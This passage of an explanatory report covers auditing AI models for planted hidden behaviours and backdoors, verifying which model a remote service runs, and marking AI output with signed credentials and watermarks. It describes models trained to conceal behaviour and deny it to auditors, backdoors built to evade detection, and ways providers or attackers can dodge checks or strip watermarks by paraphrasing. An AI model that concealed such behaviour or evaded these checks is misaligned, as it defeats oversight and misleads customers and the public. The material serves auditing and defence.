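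In a larger exercise, *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) used an AI agent instead of human auditors. They planted 14 behaviours, including flattery and a secret preference for Russia's interests, in 56 models and trained every model not to confess. In the main experiments, which used models with 70 billion weights, the agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools.

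The agent identified the behaviour in 35.5 percent of its investigations using ordinary conversation alone. The best extra tool, which had another model write varied openings for the target to continue, raised this to 58 percent. On the models that were hardest to audit, its average success rate across all tools was 22 percent. Tools that examined the models' internals did worse than the best prompting tools, partly because the agent followed false leads or failed to interpret the evidence.

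The agent could make ten guesses per investigation, so these figures overstate how well it would do in practice. But it ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model by the standards of late 2026, and a newer agent might do better. Every model in the benchmark had a hidden behaviour, so the success rates don't show how often the agent would report one in a model that had none.

*Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) gives an idea of how often such a search might raise false alarms. Its automated auditor examined answers from an unaltered model with 70 billion weights and correctly concluded that the model had no hidden behaviour in only 8 to 53 percent of trials, depending on the model's instructions. The auditor did worst when the instructions forbade the model to deny having goals. In those trials, the auditor usually reported a vague aim, such as keeping users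 engaged, that could describe almost any chatbot.

Very few tests have involved models larger than this. The trading firm Jane Street planted backdoors in three models with 671 billion weights each and challenged the public to find them. *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models*, a blog post by one of the participants, lists approaches that did not quite work, including sending the models a wide variety of prompts.

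### What the mathematics rules out

Better tools would improve these results but could not make detection certain. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that some backdoors can evade any efficient search, if standard cryptographic assumptions hold.

Their first proof uses digital signatures, the same tool that protects model files. The attacker adds a hidden signature check to a model. If the input contains a valid signature, the model gives the answer the attacker wants. Otherwise it behaves exactly like the original. Finding an input that reveals the difference would require forging a signature, which nobody can do in a reasonable time if the signature scheme is secure. This proof applies to inspectors who can only send inputs and read the answers, but an inspector with the weights might notice the added check.

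The second proof covers inspectors who have the weights and even the training data, but only for some simple kinds of model. The attacker hides the backdoor in the random numbers used in training. For one kind of model, the proof assumes that no efficient program can find a faint pattern in noisy data. Finding that pattern is closely related to the problems that some newer forms of encryption rely on.

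Both proofs of undetectability cover only backdoors built with great care by an attacker who controls the training or the finished model. Someone who only plants documents on the web lacks that control and can't choose how the model will store what it learns. The backdoors in *Sleeper Agents* and the Microsoft tests came from ordinary training on bad examples, and they left traces that a scanner could use. The second proof also does not cover large language models.

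The proofs therefore matter most when the developer or an insider is dishonest. In that case, a record of the training can help where inspecting the model can't. If outsiders can replay the training and the developer could not choose the random numbers, the developer cannot hide the second kind of backdoor.

### Why scanning a whole hub produces mostly false alarms

When a backdoor scanner is run on a whole hub, most of its alerts can be wrong because bad models are probably rare. Ancestry tests have the same problem. In an example with made-up numbers, a hub has a million models, of which 100 have a backdoor. The scanner detects 95 percent of the backdoored models and wrongly flags 1 percent of the clean ones.

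| | Models | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| With a backdoor | 100 | 95 |
| Clean | 999,900 | about 10,000 |

Fewer than 1 in 100 alerts would be correct, and someone would have to investigate about 10,100 models. The human team in the UK exercise spent 32 hours per model in its first attempt. At that rate, the investigation would take one person about 180 working years. That team also got four of its five models wrong.

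A second scanner with the same error rates could check only the flagged models. If the two scanners' errors were independent, a manageable list of about 90 bad models and 100 clean ones would remain. However, the errors are unlikely to be independent. For example, both scanners might flag a clean model that is unusually easy to jailbreak.

For half the alerts from a single scanner to be correct, its false-alarm rate would have to be about 1 in 10,500. To show that rate with 95 percent confidence, its makers would have to test more than 31,000 clean models without a false alarm. They would also have to be sure those models were clean.

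Scanners are more useful when investigators already have reason to suspect certain models. Suppose they trace a poisoned dataset to 50 models and expect five to have a backdoor. The same scanner would probably flag all five or miss one, and it would have about a 36 percent chance of wrongly flagging at least one of the other 45. The investigators would also know what the poisoned examples were meant to teach, so they could test for that behaviour directly, as a chemist tests for a known poison.

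## Check which model a remote service is running

A customer who reaches a model only through an API cannot hash or inspect its weights. Similarly, a hospital patient given a loose tablet in a paper cup may have the right medicine but has no seal to check.

A provider may have commercial reasons for serving something other than the advertised model. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) points out that a smaller or more heavily quantized model costs less to run, and that a provider may reroute requests to another version when the right one is overloaded. A mistake can look the same as a deliberate substitution from outside. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) describes a bug at Anthropic that went undetected for weeks and kept the most likely tokens from being chosen, so some replies to English prompts contained Thai or Chinese characters. An intruder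 could also be responsible for a change in the service.

### Simple checks that fail

Users can ask a model what it is, but the answer is unreliable. Cai and colleagues found that models usually gave their family and developer, but correctly answered questions about their size or quantization less than 5 percent of the time. A provider can also add a hidden instruction telling the model to give another name.

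Standard exams don't help much either, because an altered model can score almost the same as the original. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, Llama 3 70B scored 78.2 percent and an 8-bit version scored 77.8 percent. A dishonest provider could also recognise well-known exam questions and send only those to the genuine model.

A customer also can't compare answers word for word with those of a local copy. Cai and colleagues tried this on 100 questions with randomness switched off, so that the software always picked the most likely token. The services' outputs never matched the local ones exactly. Rounding differences build up in a long calculation, as they do when someone replays a training run. Karvonen and colleagues cite an experiment in which one prompt, run 1,000 times through the same software, produced 80 different outputs.

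### Comparing two sets of answers

The alternative is to compare many answers statistically. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) sets out the method that later work builds on. The customer sends the same prompts, with the same settings, to the service and to a trusted copy of the published weights. The null hypothesis is that the two have the same probability of giving any particular answer.

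The test measures how far apart the two sets of answers are, using a quantity called the maximum mean discrepancy. It starts by counting the positions at which two answers have the same token or character:

distance = average matches within the reference set + average matches within the service's set − 2 × average matches between the sets

Suppose the reference answers are "the cat sat" and "the cat ran", and the service's answers are "the dog sat" and "the dog ran". The two answers within each set share two words. Answers from different sets share 1.5 words on average, so the distance is 2 + 2 − 2 × 1.5 = 1.

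Two samples from the same model will also differ a little by chance. To allow for this, the software can use shuffling, as in the ancestry test on weights. It pools all the answers, splits them at random into two groups about 1,000 times, and counts how often the two groups are at least as far apart as the original samples.

With 25 prompts and 10 answers to each, the test detected altered versions of a model 77.4 percent of the time (the median across several kinds of change), with a false-alarm rate of 5 percent. In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues used it to audit 31 endpoints, each one company's service for one model, across nine companies and four Llama models. Each audit cost less than a dollar. Eleven endpoints differed from the weights Meta had released. Perplexity's version of Llama 3 8B differed from Meta's about as much as an entirely different model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, did.

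Liang is a co-founder of Together AI, which passed every test. The paper discloses this and states that no provider received the results before publication.

The 11 failures don't show that anyone acted in bad faith, because a small formatting difference can also make a service fail. In *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025), the distance test flagged Hugging Face's service for a Mistral model in every trial. The service was leaving out the space at the start of each answer. When the researchers restored it, the test flagged the service in only 21 percent of trials.

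### Partial substitution and honest variation

A provider can try to avoid detection by substituting another model for only some requests. Cai and colleagues found that when an 8-bit version supplied a fifth of the answers, the distance test flagged the service no more often than it would flag an honest one. Asking the same question ten times may also alert the provider to the audit.

Zhu and colleagues therefore designed a test that uses prompts from real conversations and sends the service each prompt only once. For each prompt, the customer generates 100 answers with the reference model, then ranks them together with the service's answer by how predictable their tokens are to that model. If the service runs the same model, its answer is equally likely to land anywhere in the ranking. Over 100 prompts, too many of the service's answers near one end suggest a different model.

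This test was good at detecting hidden instructions that disable a model's safety training, and generally better than the distance test at detecting 4-bit versions. But neither test could reliably detect 8-bit versions of two of the three models Zhu and colleagues tried. They also did not test their method against a provider that knows how it works and sends the most revealing prompts to the genuine model.

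Both methods can mistake an honest provider's settings for a substitution. Providers change the temperature, which controls how random the choice of tokens is, or discourage repetition, or add instructions of their own, often without documenting it. *API-TAIL* (2026) makes allowance for this in three steps:

1. The customer uses the published weights to calculate how improbable each of the service's answers is.
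2. The software finds the temperature at which these scores average out to zero. This removes most of any shift that affects all the answers alike.
3. It counts the answers that are still far too improbable, and flags the service if there are more of them than any of 16 to 19 honest configurations would normally produce.

On 26 endpoints that the researchers classed as honest, the test's false-alarm rate never exceeded 6.9 percent. In 13 of 16 settings, the test, with 200 requests costing less than 16 cents in API charges, had at least a 69 percent chance of detecting a service that substituted a tenth of its answers. Versions of the two earlier tests, adjusted to tolerate the same honest configurations, never detected the main substitutes at that rate.

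The hardest substitute to detect was an older release of the same model. When the developer's own platform supplied answers from Qwen3.6-27B in place of Qwen3.8-27B, with ordinary user settings, the test never detected a 10 percent substitution, even with 400 requests. It detected a 25 percent substitution only 7 percent of the time. The honest configurations also differ somewhat in numerical precision, so the test is better suited to detecting a different model than a mildly compressed copy of the right one.

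### Replaying the service's answers

A much stronger check is possible if the provider reveals a little more than its answers. The checker runs the prompt and the finished answer through a trusted copy of the model in a single pass and compares the results with the provider's. The single pass is faster than generating the answer one token at a time.

In *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025), the provider records the 128 largest activations in the model's last layer once every 32 tokens and compresses them into 258 bytes. Large activations are the least sensitive to rounding. The checker recalculates them and allows up to 38 of the 128 to differ in rough size. Honest runs on different hardware and software had at most 28 such differences, while runs with a secretly altered prompt had at least 67, so the check classified every run in the tests correctly. But the margin between 8-bit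 and 16-bit calculation was small, and Ong and colleagues expect slight fine-tuning and minor prompt changes to be much harder to detect.

*INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes a training project that used TOPLOC to check work done on strangers' computers. Checking took as little as a hundredth of the time needed to generate the answers. The project could check batches at random and penalize any that failed, so cheaters couldn't predict which batches would be checked.

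Karvonen and colleagues developed a more compact fingerprint, Activation-DiFR, which could distinguish a 4-bit model from the original almost perfectly using two tokens. But fingerprints of this kind show only that the genuine model processed the text, not that it wrote it. A provider could have a cheaper model write the answer, then run the genuine one over it to make the fingerprint. Running both models reduces the savings from cheating, which may discourage a provider that wants to save money but would not discourage an intruder who wants to change the answers.

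Token-DiFR, from the same paper, also checks how the service chose its words. Many services pick each token by adding a random number to every candidate's score and taking the highest total. A checker that knows the seed, the starting value that determines the random numbers, can repeat the choice. Suppose the checker's totals are 5.3 for "river", 5.2 for "stream" and 1.1 for "invoice". Rounding could easily explain why the service wrote "stream" instead of "river", but it could not explain "invoice".

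More than 98 percent of tokens normally match. Token-DiFR could identify a 4-bit model within about 300 tokens, but it needed 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect a smaller change, storing the model's working data in 8 bits. With one model on mixed hardware, the standard version of Token-DiFR could not reliably detect a rise in temperature from 1.0 to 1.1.

This check requires the provider to disclose its sampling method and let customers set the seed. Without that cooperation, a customer can still test a service at temperature zero, where there is no randomness to reproduce. Karvonen and colleagues tested five companies serving Llama 3.1 8B this way in November 2025. Two companies' outputs were close to what the advertised model would produce, and the other three diverged more. At least two of those three used an older chat template and system prompt, which probably explains much of the difference.

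| Method | What the provider must reveal | Typical size of a check | How a provider could evade it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance test | Answers | 250 answers | Substitute only some answers, or recognise repeated prompts |
| Rank test | Answers | 100 answers | Send revealing prompts to the genuine model |
| API-TAIL | Answers | 200 answers | Substitute a close relative of the model |
| TOPLOC | Fingerprints, about 8 bytes per token | One answer | Write with a cheap model and fingerprint with the genuine one |
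| Activation-DiFR | Fingerprints | 2 to 20 tokens | Same as for TOPLOC |
| Token-DiFR with seeds | Sampling method and seed | 300 to 5,000 tokens | Keep changes too small or rare to detect |
| Token-DiFR at temperature zero | Answers | Thousands of tokens | Serve the genuine model only at temperature zero |

### Cryptographic proofs of inference

These methods all require the checker to have the model's weights, and only fingerprinting and seed-sharing need the provider's help. With a proof of inference, the checker doesn't need the weights. The provider commits to a set of weights, then proves that those weights produced a given answer from a given prompt. The principle is the same as for proofs of training, but the proof takes far less computation.

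Proving times have fallen quickly. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) found that zkLLM, a 2024 system, took 388 seconds to prove one run of a model with 7 billion weights. In *Sable*, Solberg (2026) proved a 4,096-token sequence from a model with 32 billion weights in 92.5 seconds on one GPU. This took 41 to 50 times as long as computing the same tokens without a proof, and cost about 6.4 cents. The proof is 135 megabytes and takes 19 seconds to check on one processor core.

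The largest model so far is Llama 4 Maverick, which has about 400 billion weights and uses 16 billion of them for each token. Solberg reports that FlashProve, a system from Anthropic, proves about 111 tokens per second for this model on one GPU. By default, each FlashProve proof checks only one token, and the system does not check random sampling. Sable's proofs cover the whole reply, including the random choices and where it stops.

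Ordinary GPU arithmetic is not exactly repeatable, so both systems apply their proofs to a version of the model that calculates in whole numbers, and the provider must serve that version. In Sable's case, that version's most likely next token matched the original model's at 86.3 percent of positions. When Solberg tried this with newer models, the whole-number versions did nearly as well as the originals on two standard exams. Customers would still get a slightly different model in exchange for the proof.

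Other methods need less computation because they prove less. In *Towards Verifiable AI*, the provider commits to all the intermediate values, which takes about 6 milliseconds, and then reveals only some of them for checking. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) divided a 70-billion-weight model into 163 chunks and proved five of them, two fixed and three chosen at random, in 1,259 seconds. If a provider had tampered with one of the other 161 chunks, the three random picks would have had about a 2 percent chance of including it.

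### A worked test

Suppose a company pays for an open-weight model and checks the service every month with the distance test. The results below are made up.

The company first sets a false-alarm rate for each test. At 5 percent, an honest service would have a 46 percent chance of at least one false alarm in twelve monthly tests. The company chooses 1 percent, which lowers that chance to 11 percent but makes each test more likely to miss a real change.

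The company picks 25 prompts from its own work and collects 10 answers to each from the service. It then generates another 250 with the published weights on a rented GPU, using the same temperature, length limit and chat template. It shuffles the answers between the two sets 1,000 times, and four shuffles give a distance as large as the one between the original sets. That is 0.4 percent, below the 1 percent limit, so the company rejects the null hypothesis.

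A second test with new prompts also fails. Two failures are very unlikely to be chance, but a missing space would also cause both, so someone checks the formatting of the answers and finds no difference. The company then repeats the test with a 4-bit copy as the reference and finds no significant difference. The service may well be running a 4-bit model, although passing the test doesn't prove it.

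The company can now ask the provider specific questions:

- Which version and precision are you serving, and when did either last change?
- Which chat template, hidden instructions and sampling settings do you use?
- Do you ever send our requests to another model?
- Will you accept our seeds, so that we can replay some answers?

If the provider replies that it switched to 4-bit precision last month, the company has found an undisclosed change and can decide whether to accept it. If the provider is sure it serves the original weights, the result is more worrying, because someone may have altered the model without the provider's knowledge. The provider should then hash the files on its servers.

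### Changes that a test would miss

A statistical test compares typical behaviour, so it is poorly suited to finding a backdoor. Suppose an altered model misbehaves on one request in 10,000. A sample of 250 requests has about a 2.5 percent chance of including such a request, and one odd answer among 250 would hardly affect the distance.

Replaying real traffic gives a better chance of detecting a backdoor. If a customer keeps the seeds and replays a conversation in which the backdoor was active, the service's original output should differ sharply from what the genuine weights produce. But the customer still has to pick that conversation from among all the others.

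An attacker can also target a single customer. An auditor with a different account would then get genuine answers and find nothing wrong, so customers should run at least some tests from the account they normally use. Comparing the service with published weights also can't reveal tampering that happened before the weights were signed.

### When the weights are secret

If a developer never publishes a model's weights, customers have no independent reference. They can still save a set of answers and compare later answers with them, and Gao and colleagues also suggest using their test this way. The comparison can show that the model has changed since the first sample, but not whether the developer intended the change or whether the first version was sound. It is most useful when the provider promises to keep a named version fixed.

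A reseller's customers can check its model by comparing its answers with those from the developer's own service. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) made this comparison for unofficial resellers, or "shadow APIs", and found that one reseller's GPT-5 and GPT-4o-mini gave answers statistically different from the official ones. The paper warns that passing the test would not prove that a reseller serves the model it advertises. *KBF* (2026) uses questions at the edge of what a model knows, where the differences between models are most useful for telling them apart. In simulations, it detected 95 percent of resellers that took as little as 15 percent of their answers from a different model. Neither method can detect a change that the developer has also made to the official service.

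Only the developer can replay answers from a secret model. Developers could use DiFR on their own traffic, which might have exposed a fault like Anthropic's sampling bug sooner. Customers would still have to trust the developer's report of the result, though attestation can reduce that reliance where the trusted hardware has not been compromised.

A proof that hides the weights would give customers their own evidence of which model a provider is running. FlashProve's proofs hide the weights, whereas Solberg estimates that about 20,000 of Sable's proofs would leak a secret model's weights. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) aims to produce proofs that hide the weights without changing how a provider normally runs its model. Proving a model with only 0.6 billion weights took 450 seconds on a GPU, and the argument that this version keeps the weights secret is still incomplete.

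Even a perfect proof would show only that the answer came from the weights the provider had committed to. A customer who has never seen those weights cannot tell whether they are good. But if the customer keeps the commitment, the provider cannot replace the model later without publishing a new commitment or failing the check.

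## Mark and sign what the model produces

The checks on a remote service help the customer who sent the prompt. But many other people see a model's output second-hand, as a picture on a social network or a paragraph pasted into an email. They have no prompt to replay and may not know that a model was involved, so any evidence has to accompany the output.

Marks and signatures on a model's output can support two claims: that a particular model produced the content, and that nobody has changed it since. Signed metadata, a record attached to the file, supports both claims while it stays attached. A watermark, a statistical pattern in the content, is harder to lose but mainly supports the first claim. If a model writes a long report saying a bridge is safe and someone changes "safe" to "not safe", the watermark in the rest of the report is still there.

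### How Content Credentials work

The main standard for signed metadata is Content Credentials, published by the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). It grew out of one project at Adobe and another at the BBC and Microsoft, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026). C2PA's *Content Credentials* sets out the parts of the record. For a picture made by an AI model, the process goes like this:

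1. The program that makes the picture writes a set of assertions, which are statements about it, such as the date and the fact that an AI model made it.
2. It hashes the picture and adds the hash as another assertion. This ties the record to that picture.
3. It puts the hashes of all the assertions into a claim and signs the claim with a private key. The assertions, claim and signature together form a manifest.
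4. It stores the manifest inside the picture file. As ImgKey's *C2PA manifest structure* explains, the picture's hash skips the part of the file that holds the manifest, because adding the manifest would otherwise change the hash.
5. If someone edits the picture, the editing program can add a new manifest that describes the edits and keep the old one. The file then carries its own history.
6. The viewer's software checks the signature, hashes the picture again and compares the result with the manifest.

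C2PA recommends making a new manifest only at significant moments, such as when someone creates or exports a file. Signing takes time, and a long chain of manifests is harder to check.

A forger can delete a manifest and sign a new one with a different key, so the viewer has to know whose signature to expect, as with a signed model. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026) describes C2PA's certification programme for the companies that issue certificates and the software that makes and checks manifests.

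A valid manifest also proves less than some of its promoters have suggested. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026) points out that the specification's only security guarantees are that software following it can detect tampering with the credentials and changes to certain parts of the file. These guarantees don't cover changes to the parts that the hash skips. The paper argues that a sound system should detect a change to any bit of the file, including other metadata.

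A signature also cannot show that a picture is true. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) notes that checking a manifest cannot reveal events that nobody recorded. A camera could sign a photograph of a staged crime, or of a screen showing a fake image, and the photograph would pass every check.

### What happens when a platform removes the record

Suppose someone posts a signed picture on a social network. To save space, the network shrinks the picture and writes a new file, often without the manifest. A screenshot has the same effect. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* reports that most ways of uploading a file strip its credentials.

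To solve this, the network would have to sign its own manifest describing the resizing, much as someone who quantizes a model has to document the conversion. Copying the old manifest into the new file wouldn't work, because shrinking the picture changes its hash, and the check would fail as if someone had tampered with the picture.

An invisible watermark in the picture is another way to recover the record, because it can carry an identifier that software uses to look up the manifest in an online database. A watermark holds much less information than a manifest, but it is more likely to survive a screenshot. It can also expose a false record. If the manifest describes a camera photograph but the watermark comes from an image generator, *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* would treat the disagreement as a concrete reason to investigate.

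OpenAI has used both methods on images since May 2026 and added watermarks to audio in July. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) describes a public website where anyone can check an image for either mark. If the site finds neither, the result leaves open whether OpenAI's tools made the image.

### How a text watermark works

Copying text from a chat window usually strips any metadata, so a mark on text has to be in the words. Most current methods build on an idea that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson proposed in 2022. *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024) presents SynthID-Text, a system based on this idea that Google DeepMind designed for everyday use. SynthID-Text changes only sampling, the step in which the software picks the next token from the model's candidates,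 and doesn't affect the model's training.

Suppose a model has written "The weather today was cold and", and considers "grey" and "overcast" equally likely to come next. The example is from Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026). Normally, a random number settles the choice. A simplified version of SynthID-Text would do this instead:

1. The software combines a secret key with the last four words and uses the result to give every possible next word a score of 0 or 1. Without the key, the scores look random.
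2. It draws two candidates at random, using the model's own probabilities.
3. It keeps the candidate with the higher score, or either one if they tie.

If "grey" scores 1 and "overcast" scores 0, the software writes "grey" unless it draws "overcast" twice, so "grey" has a 75 percent chance. The scores may be reversed when the preceding four words are different, so neither word becomes more common overall. The real system draws more candidates and compares them over several rounds, like a knockout tournament.

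A program with the key can detect the watermark without the model by scoring every word in a passage and averaging the scores. Unwatermarked text should average about 0.5. In the simplified version of the watermark, a choice between two equally likely words averages 0.625. This is because the two words have the same score half the time, which gives an average of 0.5, and different scores the other half, which gives an average of 0.75.

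The difference is small, so the detector needs a fairly long passage. If every word were a choice of this kind, and the detector wrongly flagged 1 percent of ordinary texts, it would detect about a quarter of marked 50-word passages and 89 percent of marked 200-word passages.

The watermark depends on the model having a choice of words, and often only one word is right. After "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia", the next word has to be "Mathematica", so it can't carry the mark. Factual statements, computer code and lightly proofread text therefore carry a weaker mark than an essay does.

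Google gave some users of its Gemini chatbot watermarked answers and found no significant difference in how often people rated answers good or bad, according to Anthropic. This is evidence against the view of some critics that watermarking must make a model's writing worse because it steers the choice of words. Kalina Bontcheva, who co-chaired the drafting of an EU code on marking AI content, says quality suffers only in very short texts. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the drafters discussed a length threshold with the main developers and set it at 200 tokens, about 150 words.

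### How often detectors find the mark

OpenAI released test results in October 2026 for its text watermark, textGrain. At a target false alarm rate of 1 percent, the detector found the mark in about 80 percent of 200-token psychology passages and 95 percent of 400-token ones, according to *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (Rijo, 2026). The detector did substantially worse on mathematics.

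The simplified watermark shows how changing only a quarter of the words could cause such a steep fall, to 17 percent. Each score depends on a word and the four before it, so changing one word can change five scores. If someone changes a quarter of the words at random, only about 24 percent of the scores remain unchanged (0.75⁵), and detection of a 200-word passage would fall from 89 percent to about 7 percent. OpenAI's method may differ, but any watermark that relies on neighbouring words has this weakness.

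Rewriting whole sentences does more damage. *AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness* (2026) tested whether three text watermarks would be reliable enough for use in court:

| Watermark | Marked texts detected | Of those, still detected after paraphrasing |
|---|---|---|
| KGW | 30% | None |
| Unigram | 17% | None |
| SynthID-Text | 20% | 1 of 59 |

Other researchers have found SynthID-Text much easier to detect before paraphrasing than the court study did. In *SAMark* (2026), detectors found it in 99 to 100 percent of unaltered texts. The court study's detector could return "uncertain", and it did so 80 percent of the time for SynthID-Text, which probably explains much of the gap. A cautious detector avoids some false accusations but misses many marked texts.

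The two papers agree much more closely about rewriting. In *SAMark*, detection of SynthID-Text fell to between 23 and 59 percent under various attacks. The paper's own watermark is tied to the meaning of a passage instead of its exact words, and its detection rate held nearly steady as the attacks became stronger. Anyone choosing a watermark today should still expect a determined person to remove it, since paraphrasing takes one request to another model.

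#### False alarms

In theory, false alarms almost vanish in long texts. Li Chen and Kim, who designed a later watermark, give a formula in which the maximum false-alarm rate shrinks exponentially with length. If the limit is 1 in 100 for one passage, it is 1 in 10,000 for a passage twice as long. The formula treats the words' scores as independent, like coin tosses, but they aren't fully independent because people repeat phrases and quote each other.

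The court study measured a false-alarm rate of 5.4 percent for SynthID-Text. At that rate, a university that checked 1,000 essays written without AI would wrongly flag about 54. According to the study, short, familiar text, such as a standard typing-test sentence, could also pass the detection threshold by chance. A university should therefore treat a detected watermark as a reason to talk to the student and would need other evidence to prove misconduct.

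### Forged and misleading marks

An attacker can misuse a watermark without breaking it, by changing a few words in a genuine marked answer so that it recommends something dangerous. If the edit leaves most of the pattern intact, a detector would still detect the model's involvement, and readers might wrongly conclude that the model wrote the dangerous advice.

Someone could also put a genuine mark on another person's work. When Claude, Anthropic's model, translates an article, it chooses every word, so the translation carries the full watermark even though a human wrote the original. Anthropic therefore says a detected mark shows only that Claude was probably involved at some point.

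These text watermarks use the same secret key to make and to detect the mark, unlike a digital signature, which anyone can check with a public key. Anyone who stole the secret key could write any text and mark it as the model's.

Companies therefore keep the key and check texts on request. If the detector were open to everyone, an attacker could still keep editing a text until the mark disappeared. OpenAI restricts access to researchers and expert organisations that apply, but for a different reason, which is that its detector may miss watermarks or raise false alarms. Anthropic limits its text detector to groups such as regulators, journalists and independent researchers, and to some businesses that need it to comply with the law, according to *How Claude marks AI-generated content*.

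These limits are reasonable while detectors make so many mistakes, but they allow only approved people to check for a watermark, so most readers can't check a text for themselves. The FDA, by contrast, wanted medicine packages to show tampering to the person about to take the medicine.

### Who marks content, and who notices

Leica's M11-P, released in October 2023, was the first consumer camera to attach Content Credentials. Adobe builds them into its Creative Cloud programs. OpenAI has attached them to images since 2024, starting with its DALL·E 3 generator, and Anthropic attaches them to the image files Claude produces.

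Watermarking of text spread quickly in 2026. Google already used SynthID on most of its AI-generated text, images, audio and video, according to *Anthropic's Claude to watermark AI-generated text* in Information Age. By early December, Anthropic was marking text from 19 models worldwide, including some released before the EU required it. Six of the older models may not carry the mark reliably if a customer changes sampling settings such as temperature. OpenAI planned to mark eligible ChatGPT text only in the EU, but API customers anywhere can choose to turn the watermark on.

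Most readers will learn of a machine-readable mark only if the website or app displaying the content checks for it and shows a label. Uuk quotes Walter Pasquarelli of the University of Cambridge, who says AI companies will have to work with platforms to make marks visible. Pasquarelli also points to evidence that people engage much less with media once they know AI made it. A platform that earns money from engagement may therefore have a reason to keep its labels small.

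People may overlook even a visible label. In the eye-tracking experiment on painkiller packages, no participant recalled the statement about tamper-evident features. People scrolling through pictures have even less reason to look for small print, since they are not at risk of being poisoned.

### Why a missing mark is weak evidence

A missing seal on a bottle of over-the-counter medicine is a warning because the law requires nearly every such bottle to have one. Most pictures and texts have never carried a mark, so a missing mark isn't the same kind of warning. *From Forensics to Ecosystems* (2026) argues that people could treat missing metadata as suspicious only if nearly all content, whether made by a person or a machine, carried it.

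The difference is easy to calculate. Suppose half of all images are AI-made, some share of those carry a mark, and other images carry none. The chance that an unmarked image is AI-made is

unmarked AI images / (unmarked AI images + other images)

If 50 of 100 images are AI-made and 30 percent of those are marked, 35 of the 85 unmarked images are AI-made. An unmarked image therefore has a 41 percent chance of being AI-made. A viewer who hadn't checked for a mark would have guessed 50 percent, so the missing mark barely helps.

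| Share of AI images with a mark | Chance that an unmarked image is AI-made |
|---|---|
| 0% | 50% |
| 30% | 41% |
| 90% | 9% |
| 99% | 1% |

The table counts marks that reach the viewer. Suppose AI companies mark 99 percent of their images, but only one in four marks survives uploading. About 25 percent of AI images then arrive with a mark, and the chance that an unmarked image is AI-made is 43 percent. Persuading the last few companies to mark their images would make almost no difference until platforms stopped removing the marks.

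The calculation also treats all AI images alike. People who make a picture for fun have little reason to remove the mark, but someone faking evidence has a strong one. Even if 99 percent of AI images kept their marks, the deceptive ones would be concentrated in the remaining 1 percent, so a viewer would be seriously mistaken to take that figure as reassurance about a suspicious news photograph.

Marking genuine photographs avoids part of this problem, because someone faking a photograph would have to forge a trusted signature instead of deleting a mark. A newspaper could require credentials from its own photographers and question any picture that arrived without them. Missing credentials would be meaningful there because the photographers had all agreed to supply them, though the newspaper would still have to rule out staged scenes. This won't work for the general public while most cameras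 don't sign their pictures.

### What the law requires

Three sets of rules now aim to make marking common. They differ most in whether they cover text and in what they require of platforms.

| Rules | Who has to act | Main duty | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50(2) | Providers of new AI systems | Machine-readable mark on text, images, audio and video | 2 August 2026 |
| EU AI Act, Article 50(2) | Providers of systems already on the market | The same | 2 December 2026 |
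| California AI Transparency Act | AI providers with over a million monthly users | Hidden mark, optional visible label and free detection tool | 2 August 2026 |
| California AI Transparency Act | Large online platforms | Detect standard provenance data | 1 January 2027 |
| California AI Transparency Act | Makers of new cameras and other recording devices | Offer users a hidden mark | 1 January 2028 |
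| China's labelling measures | AI services and platforms | Visible and hidden labels | 1 September 2025 |

#### European Union

The later of the two EU dates comes from a law that amended the AI Act in July 2026, days before the marking duty was due to begin. The law gave systems already on the market four extra months, according to Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026). That period ended on 2 December. A company that fails to comply faces a fine of up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Jarovsky's *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026).

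A code of practice explains how companies can meet the duty. The final version appeared on 10 June 2026, and the European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026) describes it as voluntary. Companies that don't sign must still obey the Act. About 190 organisations had signed by the time Anthropic described its watermark in August.

The Act places a separate duty on deployers, the businesses and people who use an AI system to publish something. They must disclose deepfakes, as well as AI-written text on matters of public interest unless a person has reviewed it or taken editorial control. Barnes & Thornburg's *Anthropic Is Now Watermarking Claude's Text* points out that an invisible mark from the provider does not fulfil the deployer's duty for deepfakes. A company that publishes a deepfake therefore has to disclose it even if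 the file contains a valid manifest and a watermark.

#### California

An amendment signed in October 2025 delayed the start of California's AI Transparency Act from 1 January to 2 August 2026 and added duties for platforms, according to Orrick's *California delays its AI Transparency Act and passes new content laws* (2025). CEPA's *AI's Rubberstamp* reports that the act covers images, video and audio but not text. There is no equivalent federal law.

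The platform duty matters most for the problem of lost records. From January 2027, a large platform must check whether the content it distributes carries provenance data in a widely adopted format. The camera duty is weaker because manufacturers only have to offer the mark, and only on devices first produced for sale in the state from 2028. People can leave the mark off and older cameras will stay in use, so unsigned photographs will remain normal for a long time.

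#### China

China's rules come closest to the medicine model. AI services must add visible labels and put hidden ones in the file's metadata. If a service lets people download or copy content, the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Measures for Identifying Synthetic Content Generated by Artificial Intelligence* (2025) also require a visible label in the exported file. Platforms must verify, disclose and preserve the labels, according to AGORA's *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (2025).

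China's rules also prohibit anyone from maliciously deleting, altering, forging or hiding a label, or supplying tools to do so (Rahmat Lim & Partners, *China further regulates AI-generated content*, 2025). The US Federal Anti-Tampering Act protects product labels similarly.

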